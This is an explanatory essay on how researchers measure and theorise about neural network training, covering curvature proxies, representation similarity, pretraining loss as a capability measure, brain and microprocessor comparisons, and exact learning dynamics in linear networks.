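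*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) measured curvature in language models with 130 million parameters trained with Muon, a learning rule that treats each table of weights as a unit. Ordinary sharpness isn't the natural measure for this rule, so the paper defines another, the maximum curvature over steps whose size is limited the way Muon limits it. This maximum is hard to find, so a program searches from several starting points and reports the largest value it finds, which may be lower than the true maximum. The paper uses the same text at every checkpoint so that a change in the sample isn't mistaken for a change in the network.

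Adam has its own version of sharpness, which rescales each parameter the way Adam rescales its steps. Researchers can therefore use the definition of the learning rule to determine which curvature to record. Someone who logged only the standard sharpness of a large Adam run could miss the quantity that controls its stability.

Kalra and colleagues took measurements on models of up to 7 billion parameters by using a quantity that is easier to measure, the critical sharpness. At a given checkpoint, they find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which a step in the direction of the next weight update would raise the loss. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. They double or halve a trial rate until they have η_c between two values, then keep halving the interval. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

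In Karpathy's example, a gradient step of size η from a = 2 and b = 3 changes the loss from 8 to 8 − 20η + 8η², which exceeds 8 once η passes 2.5. The critical sharpness is therefore 2/2.5, or 0.8, while the ordinary sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is 1. In general, for plain gradient descent on a nearly quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues, with weights that depend on how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. Here 90% of the weight falls on +1 and 10% on −1, which gives 0.8. The critical sharpness equals the largest eigenvalue only when the gradient points exactly along the sharpest direction.

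So the critical sharpness can miss changes in the true sharpness. In small image classifiers trained on all their data at once, Kalra and colleagues saw the true sharpness climb steadily from early on, while the critical sharpness stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply. The two matched much more closely with smaller batches, and in small language models trained with Adam.

### Following a 7-billion-parameter run through its checkpoints

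Kalra and colleagues then applied their measure to the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 4 trillion tokens of web text, and a second stage used 50 billion tokens of a more selective mixture that included academic papers, Wikipedia and instructions. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and fell for the rest of pretraining. The institute ran the second stage three times, lowering the learning rate to zero each time.

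The critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose through the rest of both stages. Kalra and colleagues had expected the rise, because sharpness in smaller networks tends to settle near 2/η, which rises as the learning rate η falls. They describe their result as the first evidence of this steady sharpening in a language model of realistic size. The result is encouraging for a theory of aggregate statistics, because a pattern found in networks small enough to study closely also appeared, at least by this proxy, in a network hundreds of times larger.

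Checkpoints can also let researchers find changes that don't show up in an average. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* followed the loss on individual texts as well as on the whole collection. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on single texts sometimes dropped or jumped suddenly, even though the mix of training data stayed the same. A researcher who had saved only the overall loss, without the checkpoints, couldn't have recovered these changes later. They may not matter to a theory of the average loss, but a theory of when a network learns a particular fact has to account for them.

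### Comparing the activations of two networks

Part of Simon and colleagues' evidence for a theory is that different models develop similar representations. A network's representation of an input is its list of activations in some layer. Researchers can record two networks' activations exactly and still not know how similar they are. Shuffling the units of a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output, so the fifth unit in one network needn't correspond to the fifth unit in another. Researchers therefore compare patterns across many inputs, and there are many ways to do that.

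In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes their main measure. It gives two networks matching inputs, such as pictures for one and their captions for the other. For each input, it lists the k other inputs with the most similar activations in each network, then counts how many appear on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share four inputs, the score for that input is 0.4. The networks' similarity is the average score over all inputs, and Huh and colleagues found that it rose as models grew.

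*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores by itself. Width could do this because random activations for a few hundred inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another in a very wide layer. Two wide networks with nothing in common would then produce almost the same table of similarities, with high values for each input against itself and values near zero everywhere else. Depth can also raise the scores if a researcher compares every pair of layers and reports the best match.

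Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling how the two networks' inputs are paired, so that the activations for a picture of a dog may be matched with those for a caption about a bridge, and then computing the score again. Any similarity that remains can't come from shared knowledge about dogs, so the original score has to be higher than the shuffled one to count as evidence of convergence. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall shape of the representations. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained, including between image and text networks, but agreement about the distances between neighbours did not.

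The upward trend in Huh and colleagues' own measure therefore holds up, but the stronger idea that networks are converging on the same geometry does not. Two networks may both place "dog" nearest to "cat" and "lorry" much further away, yet differ in how much further. A theorist trying to derive the convergence should probably derive which concepts are neighbours rather than the exact distances between them.

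Even the neighbour score depends on the number of inputs and on k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, so a similarity of 0.4 means little without both. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites a 2026 finding by Koepke and colleagues that the score between vision and language models falls sharply when the set of inputs grows and k stays fixed, but remains stable if k grows in proportion. With more inputs, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are presumably closer to it and harder to rank, so the test becomes stricter.

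### Test loss as an estimate

The test loss only estimates the loss on the data distribution, although it is well defined once a researcher has chosen the test examples.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation METR, examines loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model on the same held-out text, which came from the company's own code and which the models had not trained on. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

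The reliability of such small differences depends on sample size. Suppose the loss on a single token typically varies by 1.5 around its average. The mean over 10,000 independent tokens would then be off by about 1.5/√10,000, or 0.015, which equals eight months of progress at the earlier pace. With a million tokens, the error would shrink to 0.0015. Real tokens depend on their neighbours, which makes the error larger. But all 13 models predicted the same text, so they should share much of the error, and that part cancels when they are compared.

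OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the post expresses doubt about this. The post also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A longer token holds more information and is harder to guess, so a per-token average can shift without any change in how well a model predicts the text.

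### Loss and capability

OpenAI released the figures as part of a proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should adopt perplexity as a common measure of their models' progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Microgpt's final loss of 2.37 corresponds to a perplexity of about 11. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of OpenAI's latest models below 0.8, which would mean that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2 or lower.

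Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He doesn't say where the first limit should be.

The proposal assumes that a model's loss is informative about what it can do, and there is evidence for this. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures track how capable its models seem in practice, although they measure text prediction and not success at tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on other tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training text. Those models shared an architecture, data source and tokenizer,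 so the result may not extend to comparisons between different companies' models.

One model can be more accurate than another on the same test and still have a worse loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence. On a test with two possible answers per question, a model that gives each answer a probability of 50% is only guessing, and its loss is 0.69. A model that picks the right answer 70% of the time but is always 90% confident has a higher loss, 0.76.

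Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But engineers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn much of their skill at science problems and code.

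*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show how large the gap between loss and capability can be. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, yet scores only 137. A limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

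Pachocki also asked for measurements other than perplexity, so the two scientists disagree mainly about how much weight to give the loss. Kaplan is right on the narrower scientific point, because when a model goes through heavy reinforcement learning, its pretraining loss roughly sets a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

This limits what a theory of the loss would explain. Even someone who derived OpenAI's entire curve from first principles couldn't tell from it when a model would begin to find security flaws or solve open problems in mathematics. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

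### Using the record to test an explanation

With a complete record of a training run, researchers can check any prediction about that run at any step, but they can't determine what would have happened under other conditions. In OLMo-2 7B, the learning rate fell for almost the entire run while the critical sharpness rose. The theory links the two, but researchers can't work out from the checkpoints alone how much sharpening would have occurred at a constant learning rate.

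Saved checkpoints make questions about training easier to answer, because researchers can restart from one and change something. Kalra and colleagues did this to find out how much of the original web text to keep in OLMo-2's training data while training it on mathematics. For different mixtures of web text and mathematics, they calculated the direction in which training would move the weights from the pretrained checkpoint, then measured how far the weights could move in that direction before the loss on each of several tasks increased. The best mixture by this measure was about 70% web text, which allowed the largest step without increasing the loss on any task.

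They then trained the model on a billion tokens of various mixtures, at various learning rates. The best balance between scores on school mathematics and on a broad knowledge test came at about 60% web text, close to the 70% derived from the curvature. Mathematics scores were highest with little web text and a high learning rate, but knowledge scores were lower with those settings.

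## Comparison with brains, microprocessors and the weather

Simon and colleagues write that few fast-moving sciences offer "comparable transparency in their governing equations" or as much freedom to measure. Deep learning looks far more open than a brain but about as open as other computer programs. The table compares several systems by whether researchers know the governing rules, can observe the full state, can change one part while leaving the rest alone, and can rerun the experiment.

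| System | Rules known? | Full state observable? | One part changeable? | Rerun possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning run | Yes, except the source of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes, exactly if the arithmetic is fixed |
| Animal brain | Partly; learning rules unknown | No | Sometimes | Only roughly |
| Simulated microprocessor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Turbulent flow in a laboratory | Yes | Partly | Partly | On average only |
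| Atmosphere | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Computer model of the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What neuroscientists can map and record

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, studies what happens inside trained networks. His *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why this is easier than studying a brain. He can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of pictures, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. He knows every connection and its strength, whereas a wiring diagram of a brain doesn't show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. He can also switch off a neuron or edit a single weight.

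Olah can also share the network with colleagues elsewhere, and they all know that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because probes have to be removed and animals die.

Two more of Olah's advantages come from how engineers build these networks. Many image networks apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so most of their neurons are copies of one another. By his count, the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct neurons, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. Researchers can also start with random noise and adjust it until a chosen neuron responds strongly, which shows what makes that neuron fire. Neuroscientists have tried this too, but they need an artificial network to stand in for the brain.

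The worm *C. elegans* comes closest to offering the same advantages. It has only 302 neurons, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* explains that they are identifiable and consistent from one worm to the next. Different laboratories can therefore in effect study the same neuron. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, for decades.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring predicts the worm's brain activity in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons they could activate one at a time with light, and whose other neurons glowed when active. They held 113 worms still and activated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. The second neuron reliably responded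 to the first in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%.

Randi and colleagues then built a model from the connectome to predict the size of each response. Its predictions were worse than assuming the average response for every pair of neurons. They improved when the team fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements, but remained poor. One reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 modelling study, still leaves out these drifting signals.

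The experiment involved at most about 9,000 activations, and the responses varied between trials and between worms. In microgpt, a single backward pass computes the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 4,192 parameters.

The largest map so far of a fruit fly's nervous system, described in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), covers a male's brain and nerve cord, which together are about the size of a poppy seed. Seven electron microscopes took images for 13 months, software traced the neurons, and correcting the tracing by hand took an estimated 44 person-years. The map has 166,691 neurons, compared with 139,255 in FlyWire's earlier map of a female brain.

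The journal *Cell* published the map in September 2026. The map is incomplete, although *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from the British research funder UKRI, says that scientists mapped "every connection". The software detected 312 million sites where a neuron receives a signal, but only 40.1% of the connections have a corrected neuron at both ends. That is about 125 million connections, the number that *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports. The software also missed roughly a fifth of the real sites, and roughly a fifth of those it marked were false.

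Mouse brains are far larger, and researchers have mapped only pieces of them. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the main results of the MICrONS project, which studied one cubic millimetre of tissue. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, the project recorded more than 70,000 neurons over 14 sessions while a mouse watched videos. Researchers then sliced and imaged the same tissue, and reconstructed about 60,000 neurons and 500 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons remains out of reach.

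Researchers rarely measure both neural activity and wiring in the same animal. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write that no method has yet recorded every spike (electrical pulse) from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Calcium imaging, which uses glowing markers like those in the worms, covers nearly the whole brain of a young zebrafish and about a million neurons in a mouse, but it is too slow to separate single spikes.

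Mapping a brain at this resolution destroys it, which is the worst limitation for a theory of learning. A connectome is like a single checkpoint with most of the weights' values missing, and nobody can get a second one from the same animal. Even a perfect connectome would therefore not show how the connections changed as the animal learned.

### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring and a task

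A connectome gives part of a brain's architecture. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tested how much neural activity they could predict by combining a connectome with a guess about the objective. They modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, using the known wiring between 64 types of cell. The circuit repeats in columns across the eye, so they copied it 721 times, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

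The wiring doesn't show how quickly each neuron reacts or how strongly each contact acts. Lappalainen and colleagues treated these as unknown parameters and gave all neurons of the same type the same values, which left only 734 numbers to find by gradient descent. They fed film clips into the model fly, and a small second network estimated the motion in the clips from the model's activity. Training reduced the error in these estimates. The second network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion on its own. The team trained 50 versions of the model and used no recordings from real flies.

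Then they compared the best-performing versions with 26 published studies of real fly neurons. Some cells respond more when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference biologists know. The models also correctly identified two families of cells, T4 and T5, that respond to motion in particular directions.

These predictions needed both the wiring and training on the task. Models with the real wiring and random values for the unknown parameters still predicted the responses to brightening and darkening well, but did poorly on direction. Models trained on the task did poorly if their wiring specified only which types of cell connect and not which individual cells.

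Even together, the wiring and the task didn't fully determine how the cells behave. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 versions split into three groups, in which this cell preferred upward motion (average task error 5.297), preferred downward motion (5.316) or had no preference (5.357). The correct group did best, but the group that preferred downward motion was less than 0.4% worse. A biologist who measured this cell in a living fly could rule out the wrong groups, which would also show how two types of cell that feed into it behave.

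This is good evidence that architecture and objective together determine much of what a network does, as a theory built from the ingredients requires. It isn't evidence about the fly's own learning rule, because the team used gradient descent only to find the missing numbers.

The team also tested when wiring alone is informative, using artificial networks that read handwritten digits. Assuming they knew only which units were connected, they retrained the connection weights on the same task and compared the resulting activity with that of the original network. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. Many layers in deep learning connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, so a wiring diagram of such a network would be nearly useless without the weights, which engineers do have.

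### The cost of not knowing the learning rule

Many neuroscientists would like to know the brain's learning rule, one of the three components that Richards and colleagues urged them to look for. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) worked out what neuroscientists would have to measure to find it. They trained artificial networks with learning rules they had chosen, recorded the kinds of statistics a neuroscientist might collect, and tested whether a classifier could identify the rule from those statistics.

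They used four rules. Two were the standard methods Adam and gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients. Both rely on backpropagation, which sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards. It is hard to see how a brain could do this, because its connections mostly run one way and a return path would need exact copies of their strengths. The other two avoid this problem. Feedback alignment sends errors back through separate random weights, and information alignment adjusts those backward weights during training so that they preserve information between layers.

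The team also varied the task, architecture, batch size and random seeds. Labelling photographs, learning from unlabelled photographs and recognising spoken words in noise each used six architectures, and labelling small pictures used four shallower ones, making 22 combinations of task and architecture. The team trained each of these with every combination of the four rules, three batch sizes, two seeds for the starting weights and two for the order of the data, giving 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,056 networks.

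Nayebi and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints of each network, one at the start of training and one after every five passes through the training data, up to 100 passes. At each checkpoint they measured every layer's weights, its activations and how strongly its outputs responded to small changes in its inputs. They summarized these measurements with 24 statistics, such as the median weight and the overall size of the activations. This produced 20,736 layer histories, each a list of up to 504 numbers.

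They trained three kinds of classifier on three quarters of the histories and tested them on the rest, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It rarely confused one rule with another, and it did about equally well with weights, activations or input responses alone. When the classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse Adam with momentum, which is understandable because both get their direction from the same gradient.

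Such a test could be too easy, because layers from one network could apparently end up in both the training and the test histories. A classifier might then have recognised the network instead of the learning rule. But the random forest did almost as well on architectures it had never seen. It did worse when the team held out a whole task, especially the one with unlabelled photographs or the one with shallow networks. The learning rates also differed between rules. On the larger image networks, they were 0.125 for momentum and information alignment and 0.001 for the other two. The classifiers may have used this difference, although they most often confused Adam and momentum, whose learning rates differed by a factor of 125.

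The classifiers easily separated networks trained with momentum from those trained with information alignment, although the two methods gave similar accuracy on the photographs. This suggests the classifiers weren't simply detecting how well each network performed.

Real recordings are incomplete, so the team also tested the classifiers with data removed. They did better with a few checkpoints spread widely over training than with the same number close together. Classifiers trained on one third of the training period did worse on the other thirds. When the team added noise and kept only a sample of the units, activations remained the most informative, while noise quickly made the weights uninformative. A few hundred units, about 0.003% of the total, could be enough to tell feedback alignment from information alignment. This is encouraging for neuroscientists, who can record the activity of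 a few hundred neurons much more easily than the strengths of their connections.

But these recordings have to be made during learning. A study by Kunin and colleagues found that time-averaged recordings from adult monkeys couldn't distinguish between many kinds of learning rule, even with the architecture fixed.

Building the classifier took 1,056 training runs, and it can only pick one rule from a list of four. If a brain used a fifth rule, the classifier would still pick one of the four. It also wouldn't give the equation, the learning rate or the batch size, which anyone can read in a few lines of Karpathy's file. But the experiment also supports the search for regularities, because it shows that, across very different architectures, a learning rule leaves a recognisable trace in simple averages.

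### A microprocessor that anyone can record

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines what neuroscientists could learn if they had complete access to a brain. In place of a brain, it uses a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and written a program that simulates each one, generating about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods.

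First they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from working. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that a particular game happens to need, though a neuroscientist might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

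Next they looked for transistors whose switching varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Several switched much more at some brightness levels than at others, but none had a direct role in setting the brightness. Sorting the transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Activity averaged over small regions of the chip had rhythms that looked much like brain waves.

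Some methods found real features of the chip. One reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Another inferred which regions influence which and was partly right. But none came close to the description an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result.

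Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data is not enough for understanding. They list several things that would have helped, including control over the exact code the chip was running, and say the most obvious is better theory. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. Without that idea, they missed the adders in the 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

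*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, argues that the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case, because parts can matter in combination. Disabling each pair of the 6502 microprocessor's 3,510 transistors in turn would take about 6.2 million runs, and disabling every possible group would take 2³⁵¹⁰.

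The microprocessor gives us reason to doubt that measurement alone will produce a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues prefer aggregate statistics, but the chip's aggregate statistics were regular too. The strength of its rhythms fell roughly as a power of their frequency. Some researchers take this pattern as a deep sign of how brains organise themselves, but in the chip it was a by-product of running the game. A power law in a network's loss could be equally uninformative, unless someone can derive its exponent from the ingredients and predict how the exponent changes when the ingredients change.

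However, the result doesn't show that a theory of training is impossible. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the chip computes, a question closer to mechanistic interpretability than to learning mechanics. And the 6502 does have a short, satisfying explanation, which their methods missed. Failing to find order in a network's measurements is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Known equations in physics

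Physicists have known the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion since the 19th century. When water moves slowly through a pipe, they can use these equations to derive the pressure needed to push it through. When it moves faster, the flow breaks into swirls and becomes turbulent. The same equations still apply, but engineers calculate the pressure from formulas whose constants come from experiments. They design reliable pipelines this way, just as AI companies plan training runs with scaling laws fitted to earlier runs.

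Turbulence also has a law that lies between a fitted curve and a derivation. An argument that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941 starts from the assumption that large swirls pass their energy to smaller ones at a steady rate ε, and that over a middle range of sizes nothing else matters. Let k be one divided by the size of a swirl (up to a constant), and let E(k) describe how the energy is spread over k. The units of E are m³/s², those of ε are m²/s³ and those of k are 1/m. The only way to combine ε and k so that the units match is

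E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

where C is a plain number, about 1.5, which comes from measurement. The exponent −5/3 agrees closely with experiments, although Kolmogorov's argument never solves the Navier–Stokes equations. If theorists could explain the exponents of neural scaling laws this well, it would be a major success for learning mechanics. It still wouldn't meet the strict demand of Simon and colleagues, because Kolmogorov assumed the steady flow of energy and didn't derive it.

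Weather forecasters also know the main equations, but their measurements don't cover the whole atmosphere. Their models divide the air into boxes that are often kilometres wide and use approximate formulas for clouds smaller than a box. Small errors grow, and forecasts for a particular day lose most of their value within about two weeks. Forecasters therefore run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting points and report the fraction of runs in which it rains. Seasonal averages are much steadier than daily weather, just as average test scores vary less across random seeds than individual answers do.

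Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, had a more basic difficulty. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the underlying equations in 1954, but for decades nobody could prove that the quantum version was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of this on 26 October 2026. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the five outside experts who accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. The proof covers half of a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. In late November, nobody had yet proved the other half, the "mass gap", which is the claim that the theory's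 lightest particle has a mass above zero.

So people can have the exact equations for 70 years and still not know basic facts about them. But even without the proof, physicists had long used computers to calculate particle masses from the wider theory of the strong force, and the results agreed with experiments. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions more than rigorous guarantees, so the long wait for a proof counts less against their programme than the fitted constants of turbulence do.

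### What deep learning shares with any simulation

A computer model of the atmosphere is explicit and measurable in nearly the same way as deep learning. A meteorologist can read the model's code, save every number, change the temperature in one grid box and run the model again. Some weather centres use a version of backpropagation to calculate how a forecast depends on its starting values. The simulated 6502 microprocessor is just as easy to inspect and experiment on. So deep learning isn't unusually explicit or measurable compared with other software.

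Microgpt does differ from a weather model in that the program is itself the system being studied. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Weather models and brain models can fail at either, because the real atmosphere or brain may not behave as the code assumes. When a forecast is wrong, the fault may lie in the equations, the measurements or the size of the grid boxes. If a theory of microgpt's training makes a wrong prediction, the fault can't be that the code misrepresents the network.

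A chess program or a password scrambler also has this advantage, but people designed what it does step by step. Deep learning is unusual because scientists have the same open access to a trained network as to other software, yet nobody designed the network's contents, so they have to discover how it behaves, as they do with natural systems.

Deep learning's learning rule is also simpler than the rules of most complex systems. Under gradient flow, every parameter moves to lower the same number, the loss, so the loss can never rise. The atmosphere has no number that its motion always lowers. Adam and large steps weaken this property, and reinforcement learning changes the data as the network learns, but the property still gives theorists a starting point that turbulence researchers don't have.

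Deep learning is at a disadvantage because of its data. A physicist can simulate water in a pipe from the pipe's shape, the pressure and a few properties of water, which fit on a single page. Training a language model takes trillions of tokens, which can't be reduced to a page of numbers.

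## Deriving the course of training in simplified networks

For a few simplified networks, theorists can calculate the training curve before training, using only a short list of numbers that summarizes the training set. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the best-known case, the linear network.

### A linear network with two layers

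A linear network has layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where x is a list of inputs and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. One layer could compute the same function, since W₂W₁ is also a table of weights. But two layers train differently from one, because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights. The loss can stay nearly flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, as it sometimes does in ordinary networks.

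Suppose the network has two inputs and two outputs, and the correct answers are y₁ = 4x₁ and y₂ = x₂. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Write down the gradient. The loss is half the squared error, added up over the examples. Because the network is linear, the examples affect the gradient only through two tables: Σ, which holds the correlations among the inputs, and C, which holds the correlations between inputs and outputs. With very small training steps (gradient flow), the weights follow

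   τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Σ) and τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ

   where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns.
2. Whiten the inputs, which means mixing and rescaling them until they are uncorrelated and equally variable. Σ then drops out of the equations, and C holds everything about the training set that matters.
3. Split C into modes. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, writes any table as a sum of modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value s is the strength of the link. Here one mode links x₁ to y₁ with s = 4, and the other links x₂ to y₂ with s = 1.
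4. Align the starting weights with the modes, so that each mode has its own path through the hidden layer. The modes then never interact. If a mode has strength b in the first layer and c in the second, it follows

   τ db/dt = c(s − bc) and τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)
5. Balance the layers. These equations keep b² − c² constant, so layers that start equal stay equal. The mode's strength in the whole network is a = bc. The product rule gives τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a), and when b = c this becomes

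   τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. A mode grows slowly while it is weak, fastest at half strength, and slowly again as it approaches s. If it starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

and the mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). From a₀ = 0.001, that happens at about 1.04τ for the mode with s = 4 and about 3.45τ for the mode with s = 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, these times are around steps 1,040 and 3,450.

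| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The loss drops steeply, barely changes between 1.5τ and 2τ, and then drops again. The steps are this distinct only because the starting weights are small. If a₀ is a thousand times smaller, the two modes reach half strength at 1.90τ and 6.91τ, and the plateau between them is much longer.

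Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on networks that broke some of its assumptions. The training set had 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a family tree so that items on nearby branches shared more features. They trained linear networks from small random weights, and networks with tanh, an S-shaped nonlinear function. The formula matched both reasonably well, although the nonlinearity and competition between the modes both delayed learning. They warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task, and that it should fail once the weights grow large enough for the nonlinearity to matter.

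The theory also predicted that if the starting weights are aligned and each depth uses its best learning rate, adding layers increases the number of training steps only up to a finite limit. The best learning rate should shrink in proportion to 1/depth. Saxe and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using linear networks with up to 99 layers of weights, and both held.

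The number of training steps kept growing with depth when the network started from ordinary random weights, but not when it started from random orthogonal tables, which change the direction of a list of numbers but not its length. The derivation therefore led to a practical way of initializing deep networks.

### Dropping the assumptions

In practice, starting weights aren't aligned with the modes, because nobody knows the modes when drawing the weights. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, solved the case where the first layer starts with small random weights and the second with zeros. They found that the network's input and output directions turn towards those of the data while the loss stays at its initial value, and that the time this takes doesn't depend on how small the starting weights are.

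The modes then grow, strongest first. If ρ measures the size of the starting weights, then by time t (in units of τ) the network has learned the modes with singular values above ln(1/ρ)/(2t). Saxe's formula gives the same threshold when a₀ is tiny, so assuming alignment mostly skips an early stage that isn't visible in the loss. In simulations with 500 inputs, the curves approached the predicted ones as the starting weights shrank. The inputs still had to be white, and Martin and colleagues point out that their theory covers how a network fits its training set, not how well it performs on new examples.

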